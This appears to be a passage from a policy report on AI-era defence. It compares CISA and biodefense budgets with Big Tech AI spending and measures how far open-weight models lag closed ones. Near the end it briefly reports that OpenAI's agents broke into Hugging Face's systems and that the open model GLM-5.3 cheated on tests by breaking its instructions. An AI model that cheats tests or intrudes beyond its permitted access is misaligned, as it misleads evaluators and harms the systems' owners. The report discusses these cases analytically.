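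The 2027 request would eliminate 867 positions and leave 2,865, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Adding those 867 to the 1,000 people who left would overstate the loss of staff, because the request starts from 3,732 funded positions, many of which were empty. The previous year's request started from the same number. The Congressional Research Service found that CISA had fewer people at the end of March 2026 than the 2027 request would fund. The agency would therefore still have vacancies if Congress accepted the whole reduction, although particular teams would disappear.

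Congress had meanwhile been pushing for more staff. The 2026 agreement included $20 million for hiring into "critical positions", according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). In the statement accompanying the bill, lawmakers also told CISA to keep as large a workforce as the bill funded, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026).

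The administration later also moved to expand CISA's staff. In June, Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, said CISA probably needed about 600 more employees and that hiring them could take a year. By September, about 250 candidates were waiting for security clearances. On 25 November, the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles, expected to hire more than 400 others in the coming months, and no longer had to follow the usual hiring limits.

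MeriTalk noted that the White House did not say how large the agency would be after the hiring. If the 1,000 people who left were nearly a third of the staff, a little over 2,000 remained, and 600 recruits would bring the total to about 2,700 if few others leave. That is below the 2,865 positions in the 2027 request, so the hiring drive and the proposed cut contradict each other less than they seem to. Brooking disagrees, and told McKay that the new hiring was "not durable" while the administration was asking for a deeper cut.

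Mullin's estimate suggests that many of the people who left were needed, though some surely were surplus. Within about a year of the first departures, the secretary responsible for the agency wanted to hire more than half as many people as had left. Replacing staff also takes longer than losing them. A year of recruitment could use up much of the adaptation buffer, and new staff would still have to learn the job.

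### How well "core duties" describes the cuts

The administration says it is returning CISA to its original purpose. In the budget summary, it defines the agency's core mission as defending federal networks and making critical infrastructure (systems that daily life depends on, such as water, electricity and banking) more secure. It also promises to end "weaponization and waste". In *Amodei Remarks at FY27 Homeland Security Bill Subcommittee Markup*, Mark Amodei argued that CISA had strayed from the authority Congress gave it and that his House subcommittee's bill removed duplicate contracts and positions.

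Part of the complaint concerns CISA's former work on misinformation, which many Republicans saw as censorship. That work cannot account for much of the saving, because CISA has already ended it and spent $2 million on countering information operations in 2023, according to Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. The 2027 summary repeats the previous year's wording about the work.

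Other cuts fit the administration's description well. The request would eliminate 223 positions in a chemical plant inspection program whose legal authority has lapsed, 63 positions for bombing prevention and school safety, and 301 vacant positions that CISA judged not to be critical. If these groups don't overlap, they make up about two-thirds of the 867 positions. The increase for federal network monitoring also fits the description.

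Many of the remaining cuts fall on critical infrastructure, which the administration calls core. Cybersecurity Dive lists a $19.3 million cut to the team that tests infrastructure operators' defenses by trying to break in. CISA expects the team to run up to 240 fewer tests, a drop of about 60%. CyberSentry, which watches for intruders on the networks of participating operators, would lose three-quarters of its funding, although CISA says better technology makes the program cheaper to run. Regional operations would lose $42 million and 71 of the field advisers who help utilities and local governments. CISA would also cut $45 million in training for partners and refer them to other free courses.

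The plan for states is more mixed. CISA would gain 53 state coordinators, 50 of them junior staff who would assist the existing ones. They would replace most of the 71 lost advisers in number, but may not have the technical knowledge to help a utility secure a pump controller. States had already lost help in September 2025, when CISA stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which passes warnings to state and local governments and has since relied on membership fees.

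At a Senate hearing on 19 November 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin said that CISA had identified a threat to water systems in July and briefed states, including her own, Michigan, and that the budget would cut the program that did this work. If she is right, the request would weaken a service that helps protect critical infrastructure. The administration's account is therefore fairly accurate about federal networks but much less accurate about other networks.

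### Whether more money means more security

The hearing was for Michael LoSapio, the President's nominee to lead CISA and the chief information security officer at the software company Palantir. Slotkin asked whether he would recommend a larger or smaller budget. He said he would need to study the agency's needs first, and promised to return with an analysis of the gaps and ask for more money if necessary. "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security," he said, according to MeriTalk, adding that spending on the right solutions reduces risk.

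This is right as a general statement, and CISA's recent history supports it in a way he may not have intended. The agency's funding held roughly steady in fiscal year 2025, yet it lost much of its staff, and funding provides little protection if an agency can't use it to hire and keep skilled people.

His argument doesn't justify the cuts, however. If buying the right things is what matters, someone has to show that the testing and warnings CISA would give up are the wrong things. The order of events gives little confidence that anyone has. The administration chose which services to cut in April 2026, but CISA's new strategy, with a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities, came out only in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

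Such a review could examine the break-in tests, for example. The 240 tests cost $19.3 million, or about $80,000 each, so the program would pay for itself if one test in a hundred prevented a loss of $8 million. CISA could check how often its testers find serious vulnerabilities, how often operators fix them, and how many operators would otherwise have bought a similar test. Neither side can say what the cut would cost the public without those numbers.

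In August 2026, CISA stopped offering six kinds of free assessment to infrastructure operators, calling them redundant. That may well be true for a large power company that already hires testers. But James Lewis, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, described to McKay a local water utility with a dozen employees, one of whom looks after cybersecurity in his spare time. Such a utility is unlikely to be able to afford $80,000 for a test.

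CISA still does useful work, though it has less capacity to help others. The July warnings about water systems came after most of the departures, and in June CISA ordered civilian agencies to fix their most dangerous software flaws first. Lewis's view that the agency no longer functions therefore goes too far.

Congress may soon add to that work. In November, House Republicans introduced four bills on AI-driven cyber threats. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the bills would create a CISA board for investigating major incidents, help agencies secure the AI agents on their networks, start a pilot program to recruit AI specialists, and permanently establish in law the department's existing role in protecting the technology sector. If the bills pass but CISA's budget stays flat or falls, new work on AI would compete for funding with its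 existing services.

### Britain and the European Union

The closest British counterpart to CISA is the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organizations, warns them of threats and helps them respond to serious attacks. It is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and is funded from the account that Britain's intelligence agencies share. The government publishes no separate budget for it to compare with CISA's $2.6 billion.

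The broader British figures cover several purposes. The National Cyber Strategy of 2022 promised £2.6 billion over three years, or nearly £900 million a year, for cybersecurity and for replacing old government computers. In January 2026, the government announced more than £210 million for a plan to protect its own departments and public services. In purpose, both sums are closer to the American total for agencies' own networks than to CISA's help to outsiders.

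Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so it can draw directly on what the agency learns about foreign hackers. But GCHQ also conducts offensive operations, which CISA does not, and sometimes has a reason to keep a software flaw secret.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had a budget of about €27 million in 2025. CISA's is dozens of times larger, but the two agencies do different jobs. ENISA mainly gives advice, runs exercises, helps write security standards and coordinates national authorities. It doesn't monitor member states' government networks or send teams to test water utilities' security. National agencies handle most of that work, and Germany's alone has several times ENISA's budget.

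In 2025, the European Commission gave ENISA €36 million over three years to run a reserve of private companies that can help after a major attack. In January 2026, the Commission proposed broadening ENISA's mandate and giving it a much larger budget. The EU also funds cybersecurity through other programs, chiefly Digital Europe, which originally set aside about €1.6 billion for it from 2021 to 2027. A European total comparable to the American one would also have to include the budgets of 27 national authorities. Some of these budgets are as hard to isolate as Britain's. Spain's authority, for example, is part of the national intelligence service.

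## Company accounts and AI budgets: how large the gap is

Four American companies expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital investments in 2026, most of it for AI. At that rate, they spend in three and a half days what US health agencies had for medical countermeasures in all of fiscal year 2025. The gap is much smaller if only AI laboratories' research spending is counted. Including private security spending closes a large part of the gap in cyber defense but very little of it in biodefense.

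### What the largest companies are spending

The usually quoted figure is $725 billion, which the Financial Times compiled from first-quarter results as the amount that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* compares it with a record $410 billion in 2025, an increase of 77%. The figure was the top of the companies' plans rather than their best guess, so Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026) reports that they will spend "as much as" that amount.

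The Decoder's *Big tech's AI spending balloons to $725 billion this year* gives a 2025 total of $410 billion, but its company figures for that year add up to only $360 billion. Microsoft probably accounts for most of the difference. Its entry of $65 billion matches what it paid in cash in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, which leaves out leased equipment and the spending boom in the second half of 2025. Measured from $360 billion, the increase to $725 billion would be 101% rather than 77%.

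The companies have since reported their third-quarter results. The table uses company figures that the analyst Fitzgerald collected in October (*Follow the CAPEX*, 2026) and Microsoft's quarterly figure from Chittum (*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026).

| Company (billions of dollars) | Plan for 2026, as of May | Plan for 2026, as of October | Spent in the third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
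| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | up to 190 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | 190 | 170 | 45.2 |
| Meta | up to 145 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Together | up to 725 | 720–740 | 210 |

The total has hardly moved since May because Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans while Microsoft cut its own. Fitzgerald puts spending from January to September at more than $515 billion. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year will end at about $725 billion, so the old figure is still a good estimate.

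The Financial Times counted slightly less for the third quarter, $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The two counts differ mainly on Amazon, where Fitzgerald includes equipment acquired through finance leases.

The four-company total also leaves out other large spenders. International Business Times Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports that Oracle, which builds data centers for OpenAI and others, expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in its 2027 fiscal year. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centers, plans to spend $88 billion in 2026, though some of that presumably goes to rockets. Including both would bring the total to roughly $900 billion.

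On the other hand, some of the $725 billion has little to do with AI. Only $51.1 billion of Amazon's third-quarter spending was for its cloud business, and the rest includes warehouses and delivery. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) forecast that AI would make up roughly 75% of 2026 spending by the big four and Oracle, though the share may have risen since. At 75%, about $544 billion of the $725 billion would be for AI.

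### Why venture funding and laboratory costs cannot be added on top

Investors put $495.5 billion into AI companies in the first three quarters of 2026, 2.8 times as much as a year earlier, according to data from the research firm CB Insights reported in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, together close to half the total. For the third quarter, CB Insights counted $103 billion in AI investment and Crunchbase, a rival firm, counted $102 billion. However, definitions in this field are loose enough that CB Insights includes Liverpool Football Club in its list of Europe's largest startup deals.

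Much of this money is also in the $725 billion, so adding the two to get a total above $1.2 trillion would count it more than once. Suppose an investor puts $100 million into an AI laboratory. The laboratory pays Amazon $60 million of that for computing, and Amazon puts the $60 million toward a new data center. Adding venture funding, laboratory costs and capex would give $220 million, although the investor provided only $100 million.

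Startups that build data centers themselves add to the overlap. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports that data center companies and leading AI laboratories were the most common types among the eight startups that raised $3 billion or more in the third quarter. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also invest heavily in AI laboratories, so some of their cash returns to them as payment for computing.

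Venture funding has another weakness as a measure of spending. It records when a company raised money, and the company may take years to spend it.

Laboratories' spending on research and training is the closest measure of money going into new capabilities, and the hardest to find. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion for research and training. Less than half of that $5 billion went to the final training runs of models OpenAI released. The Information, a technology news site, later reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025.

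That equals the US health agencies' countermeasure funding for the whole of fiscal year 2025. At the same pace, OpenAI alone would have spent $13.4 billion in a year, more than the White House budget office's count of all federal biodefense funding for 2023. AI laboratories have raised far more money since then, so their research spending in 2026 is probably much higher.

### What governments spend on AI

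The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defense AI research in fiscal year 2025, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Private AI investment in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. In 2021, a national commission on AI had recommended raising this federal research funding to $16 billion by 2025 and $32 billion by 2026.

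CSIS argues that private funding doesn't remove the need for public research, because companies invest too little in work that benefits everyone but earns them little in the short term. Its examples are cybersecurity, privacy and interpretability (the study of how AI models reach their outputs). Some of the $3.3 billion therefore already pays for defense, so it would be a mistake to count all of it on the AI side of the comparison.

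The size of the military's AI budget depends largely on whether drones are counted. The Defense Department requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal year 2025. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for uncrewed aircraft, boats and vehicles. For 2027 the President asked Congress to raise the whole defense budget by 42%, to more than $1.5 trillion. A later edition of CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* reports that the same request would cut $3 billion from basic defense research and $1 billion from applied research.

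In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science. According to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026), the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and the administration expects their overall research funding to fall in 2027. The pledge mostly moves existing money, so adding the $5 billion to the $3.3 billion would overstate public spending.

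European programs combine public money with private pledges. The European Commission's InvestAI plan of February 2025 aims to mobilize €200 billion, of which companies had pledged about €150 billion. The plan includes a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centers. The Commission normally spends about €1 billion a year on AI through its research and digital programs.

China's government spends far more. In January 2025, it set up a 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) AI investment fund. Bank of America estimated that year that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600 billion to 700 billion yuan, with the government providing 400 billion (about $56 billion). The estimate covers construction and equipment, so it isn't comparable with an American research budget, but it suggests that the small public share of AI spending is an American and European pattern.

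Governments have strategic reasons to spend more. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, describes a growing effort to build "sovereign AI", national systems that don't depend on American or Chinese suppliers. She also reports more than $48 billion of private defense investment in 2025, but she uses "defense" to mean military technology, such as autonomous drones, very little of which would help against a pathogen or protect a hospital's computers.

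### The ratios and how they are changing

Dividing $725 billion by 365 days gives $1.99 billion a day. The health agencies' $6.7 billion for countermeasures then equals 3.4 days of the four companies' capex:

$$\frac{\$6.7\text{ billion}}{\$725\text{ billion}/365\text{ days}} \approx 3.4\text{ days}$$

The same calculation gives 5.7 days for the $11.3 billion that the President requested for all federal biodefense in 2023, 1.3 days for CISA's $2.6 billion, and about 72 minutes for the $100 million a year in state and local cyber grants.

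The gap looks slightly wider at the latest pace. The four companies spent about $2.3 billion a day in the third quarter, which reduces the countermeasure budget to the equivalent of 2.9 days of their spending. With Oracle included, the rate was about $2.5 billion a day, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, and the budget equals 2.7 days.

The growth rates are even further apart than the amounts.

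| Spending | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of four companies | $410 billion (2025) | $725 billion (2026 plan) | +77% |
| BARDA, BioShield and pandemic influenza | $2.15 billion (FY2025) | $2.21 billion (FY2026) | +3% |
| All PHEMCE health agencies | $6.7 billion (FY2025) | $6.7 billion (FY2026 request) | about 0% |
| Civilian agencies' cybersecurity | $12.6 billion (FY2025) | $12.5 billion (FY2026) | –1% |
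| CISA | $2.88 billion (FY2025) | $2.61 billion (FY2026) | –9% |

None of these changes allows for inflation, which would turn the small increase for BARDA and its companion funds into roughly no change.

In 2025 the four companies spent about $1.12 billion a day, so the same $6.7 billion equaled 6 days of capex. The figure fell to 3.4 days entirely because the companies spent more. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, which would reduce the figure to 2.4 days even if Congress cut nothing.

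The ratio of AI investment to public spending on biodefense and cyber defense is a poor guide to whether protection is getting better or worse. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's planned spending to rising memory chip prices. Paying more for the same chips widens the spending gap without making attackers more capable.

The gap could also shrink because companies cut AI spending, which would leave nobody better protected. Capital spending by the four companies and Oracle reached $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion in cash their businesses generated, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. They have to cover the difference from reserves, borrowing or share sales. In a Bank of America survey that PYMNTS cites, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large AI spenders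 to announce a cut within six months. If the companies halved their capital spending, the countermeasure budget would equal almost a week of it, but the vaccine stockpile would be no larger.

### How fair the comparison is

The companies build data centers and sell to customers in many countries, while the $11.3 billion covers only the US government's biodefense spending. Adding Britain's £1.5 billion, the roughly €1 billion a year planned for the EU's health emergency authority, and the yearly sums for CEPI and the Pandemic Fund brings the total to about $15.6 billion, or just under eight days of capex instead of 5.7. This total leaves out China, Japan and most European national budgets and counts some American contributions twice, but even doubling it would give only about 16 days.

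Capex also buys equipment and buildings that last for years. Alphabet said that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, with useful lives of about six years, and 35% to data centers, with lives of seven to 40 years. If the whole $725 billion had that mix and the buildings lasted 20 years, the cost per year of use would be about $91 billion. The countermeasure budget equals almost four weeks of that cost. However, this adjustment understates the companies' annual costs, because they are still using equipment from earlier years and plan to buy more next year. It also leaves the countermeasure budget unadjusted, although vaccines and drugs last for several years too.

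Companies also expect to profit from their AI investments, while a stockpiled vaccine earns nothing. Similar spending on AI and defense would therefore be a strange target. Whether defense spending should at least rise in proportion to risk is a question to study with economic models.

Counting the entire $725 billion on the attackers' side would be wrong, because the same data centers also serve defenders and many customers who are neither, and Meta uses much of its computing to rank posts and choose advertisements. No company reports how much of its computing serves each purpose, so any estimate of the defensive part is a guess.

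Given these objections, capex is mainly useful as a measure of how fast the industry is growing. Spending on research and training is a better denominator for the cost of creating new capabilities. The table shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Its row for laboratories is an illustration that assumes five laboratories, each spending at OpenAI's pace in early 2025.

| Compared with | Dollars | Countermeasures, $6.7 billion | Federal biodefense, $11.3 billion | CISA, $2.6 billion |
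|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capex, 2026 plan | $725 billion a year | 3.4 days | 5.7 days | 1.3 days |
| AI share of that capex, at 75% | $544 billion a year | 4.5 days | 7.6 days | 1.7 days |
| AI venture funding, January–September 2026 | $495.5 billion in 273 days | 3.7 days | 6.2 days | 1.4 days |
| Research and training at five laboratories (illustration) | $67 billion a year | 37 days | 61 days | 14 days |
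| US non-defense AI research, FY2025 | $3.3 billion a year | 2 years | 3.4 years | 9.5 months |

The defensive budgets look about eleven times larger relative to AI spending if we count laboratory research instead of capex. They look larger still if we count only final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that those runs cost OpenAI less than $2.5 billion in 2024, and the countermeasure budget is more than two and a half times that. This measure is too narrow for most purposes, though, because a laboratory has to pay for earlier experiments to get to the final run.

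The US government spends about twice as much on countermeasures as on non-defense AI research, and countermeasures remain the larger budget after adding the $1.8 billion for military AI. Adding the $13.4 billion for autonomous systems instead makes public AI spending larger, and the countermeasure budget then equals about five months of it. The very large gap is therefore between private AI spending and public defense, and a government could not close it by moving money out of its own AI research.

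### Private money for defense

The defensive total should also include private spending, which is large in cyber defense. Gartner, a market research firm, forecast in July 2025 that organizations worldwide would spend $213 billion on information security that year and $240 billion in 2026. Companies account for most of the spending in Gartner's figures, but the figures also include government purchases, so adding CISA's budget would count some money twice.

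Security spending in Gartner's forecast equals about a third of the four companies' capex for 2026, or 121 days of it. That gap is much smaller than the one for CISA, whose budget equals 31 hours of capex. Security spending equaled about half of capex in 2025, and the gap is widening because security spending grows by about 13% in Gartner's forecast while capex grows by 77%.

The $240 billion figure overstates the protection available against new AI attacks, because the money pays for password systems, compliance paperwork and replacements for old tools as well as for finding and fixing dangerous flaws. Some of it goes to the companies building the data centers, including Microsoft, which said in 2023 that its security business brought in more than $20 billion a year.

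Private investors put new money into products that customers are ready to pay for. Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026) cites figures from the investment firm DataTribe on the earliest funding rounds for American startups in the third quarter. Over a third of the cybersecurity deals were for AI security, and most of those startups were working on ways to secure AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Companies that use agents will buy these products, but a rural hospital with ten-year-old software needs something else and has little money to pay for it. The number of early cybersecurity deals also fell for a second quarter in a row while early funding elsewhere rose, though DataTribe says this may be ordinary variation.

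AI companies and their foundations have started to fund defense directly. Their announcements mix several kinds of help.

| Program | Amount | What the defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, curing diseases and AI resilience | $25 billion | A long-term pledge |
| OpenAI Foundation, four causes | at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026 | Planned spending, with no published share for biosecurity |
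| Anthropic's Project Glasswing (April 2026) | up to $100 million | Credits for using its Mythos Preview model |
| Anthropic's gifts to open-source security groups | $4 million | Cash |
| OpenAI's cyber defense offer (February 2026) | $10 million | Credits for using its models |
| Red Queen Bio, a biodefense startup | $15 million, in a round that OpenAI led | Cash, in exchange for shares |
| OpenAI's biodefense plan (June 2026) | no amount | Access to models and expert help |

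The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) lists its four causes as life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programs. Biosecurity is one of three areas within AI resilience, along with AI's effects on children and the safety of AI models. If the foundation divided $1 billion equally among the four causes, and the AI resilience share equally among its three areas, biosecurity would get about $83 million, which equals one hour of the four companies' capex. The real share could be several times that, or less. The full $1 billion would equal 12 hours of capex.

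The $25 billion is more than twice the federal biodefense total. But the foundation has not said how much will go to resilience rather than to curing diseases, or how quickly it will spend the money. Its wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so how much it can eventually give depends on the company's value.

Credits are worth less to most defenders than their face value. They give free use of one company's model, but they can't be used to pay the engineers who have to check and install fixes. They also cost the AI company less than the list price to provide. Project Glasswing offered 25 times as much in credits as in cash. Credits may be exactly the right help for a large software maker that had skilled staff but lacked access to a leading model. A small water utility without such staff would get much less out of them.

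### Why private money helps cyber defense more

Businesses buy cyber defense to avoid their own losses, but governments are almost the only buyers of biodefense, so it has nothing comparable to the $240 billion spent on cyber defense. Drug companies have large research budgets, but they spend them mainly on diseases with paying patients. Adding every biodefense sum in the table above, even including the foundation's whole $1 billion, would raise the countermeasure budget from the equivalent of 3.4 days of capex to 3.9 days.

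AI models are also more useful by themselves in cyber defense than in biodefense. A model can find a flaw, write the fix and test it on the same computers, so credits can buy a good part of the work. A biologist who gets a promising drug design from the same model still has to make the drug, test it on animals and people, manufacture it and deliver it to clinics.

In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI offers trusted organizations the use of GPT-Rosalind, its biology model, to help develop countermeasures and detect outbreaks earlier. But it also writes that "Biology is physical", and that progress depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing and public health services. It suggests that governments fund facilities for validating the results and strengthen manufacturing and delivery. If OpenAI is right, better models will produce more candidate vaccines and drugs for BARDA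 to test and buy, which could increase the need for public money.

In cyber defense, private spending is large but very unevenly spread. A bank's spending protects a county hospital only if it leads to fixes in software that both use, so the hospital still depends largely on CISA and the state grants, which are small compared with $240 billion.

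## Measurements of how fast AI capabilities spread

In 2026, the best AI models that anyone can download were roughly two to eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on which models were compared, on which tests, and when. The price of a fixed level of ability has been falling by a factor of roughly 5 to 50 a year. These figures help estimate how long a county hospital or a vaccine program has before attackers can use abilities that only a few companies have today. They don't measure that time directly, and none of the published estimates isolates the ability to help someone make a pathogen.

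### The argument for using the buffer

Toner argues that defenders should use the adaptation buffer, the time between when a few companies first reach an AI capability and when attackers can use it. The argument depends on the falling cost of reaching a fixed level of capability. The first companies to reach that level show what attackers will be able to do later, so defenders can prepare for that specific capability.

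Training an AI model to a given level of capability takes less computation than it used to, as Epoch AI's records illustrate. OpenAI used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, took about a sixth as many and scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

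For cyber defense, Toner suggests warning infrastructure operators about the attacks they will soon face, and building the newest models' abilities into common security software before attackers get the same abilities. For biodefense, her examples include antiviral drugs that work against many viruses and factories that can quickly increase production. She offers these ideas only as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

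Time alone does not make defense possible, because attack could keep improving faster than protection and leave society further behind at the end of each buffer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a similar worry from Henry Papadatos, the director of SaferAI, who says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is more hopeful because defenders can use open models too. His company used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. This example is better evidence that open models can help companies with expert engineers than that they can help hospitals.

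One partial answer to the buffer argument is that defenders can use a strong model, while few people have it, to find flaws that weaker models will later help attackers find. Once an engineer fixes a flaw and a machine's owner installs the fix, that machine is permanently rid of the flaw. Toner thinks defending with newer models can work to some extent in some cases. Backups and stocks of protective equipment reduce the damage when an attack succeeds.

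None of this helps against an attack that nobody can block or recover from. A buffer would only delay the harm, so a permanent restriction would be better if it could hold. But falling costs weaken restrictions too. Bernardi and colleagues expect limits on development and release to work less well as more developers build advanced AI. Kapoor and Narayanan make the related point in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

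Some abilities might arrive with no buffer. Toner's example is a new technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, so that the ability is widely available the day it appears.

### How to turn test scores into months

To measure a diffusion lag, researchers match an open model with a closed model on a score and count the time between them. Suppose an open-weight model comes out on date *D* with score *S*, and *T* is the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least *S*. The definition in yaroslavvb (2026), *How far behind is open-source AI?*, is then:

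$$\text{lag} = D - T$$

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic. Kimi scored 337 on an index that combines several tests. Claude had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, 29 days later, no better open model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

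The buffer for that level of ability lasted 64 days, and the level that the best open model offered in December was 93 days old. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 368. No open model had matched that score yet, so the length of its buffer was still unknown. This makes the measure awkward to use when planning a defense, because a buffer's length is known only once it ends.

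The measured lag also depends on the developer's nationality. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same day. An attacker can download either model, so the shorter lag is the one that matters for defenders.

Epoch AI used a more elaborate method for its May 2026 estimate. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it repeatedly resampled the test results and recalculated the scores, counting the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Open models lagged by an average of four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

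That rule favors open models. When the researchers instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Four months is therefore close to the shortest lag these data support, though defenders may reasonably plan around a short estimate.

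### The estimates for 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open models trail closed ones in carrying out computer attacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and a smaller set of simulated networks, where an attack takes a long chain of steps.

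DeepSeek V4-Pro arguably falls outside that range. On the main simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading model for cyber tasks even then. That suggests a lag of more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

GLM-5.2 best illustrates how much the test matters, because several groups compared it with closed models within a few weeks. One was the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency.

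| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closed model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| CAISI, all tests | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The lag doubles from the top row to the bottom, although the model is the same. An official estimate for another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is longer still, at eight months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers the American center's tests of that model in April 2026.

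AISI warns that its cyber results support no conclusions about other abilities, and the other estimates support that warning. In the American center's tests, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than overall. Epoch AI's figures show the opposite. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was further behind on cyber tasks than the four months Epoch had found for general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Since the lag on cyber tasks can be shorter or longer than the lag in general ability, it should not be used to estimate the lag in biology.

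A large jump at the frontier can also make an earlier estimate of the lag obsolete. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest gains in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI said it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat them. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's newest model significantly below the latest closed models. Six or seven months before Barry's October result is March or April, so GLM-5.3 may have been just short of the April jump or just past it.

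It is unclear whether open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated the lag at 4.4 months in September from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that Mozilla calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

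That seems too neat to rely on. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy. The individual releases that Raschka lists also show no steady decline in the lag. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026, while its successor was 64 days behind.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that equal scores mean equal ability, which may overstate the ability of open models. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models tune them harder to public tests. Part of the difference might also arise because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which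 may serve them in a degraded form. Scores can also mislead when a model cheats. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which the model broke its instructions.

### Falling prices for a fixed capability

An AI capability can be openly available but still cost too much for most attackers to use. Researchers measure how quickly that cost changes by choosing a benchmark score and tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches it at each date.

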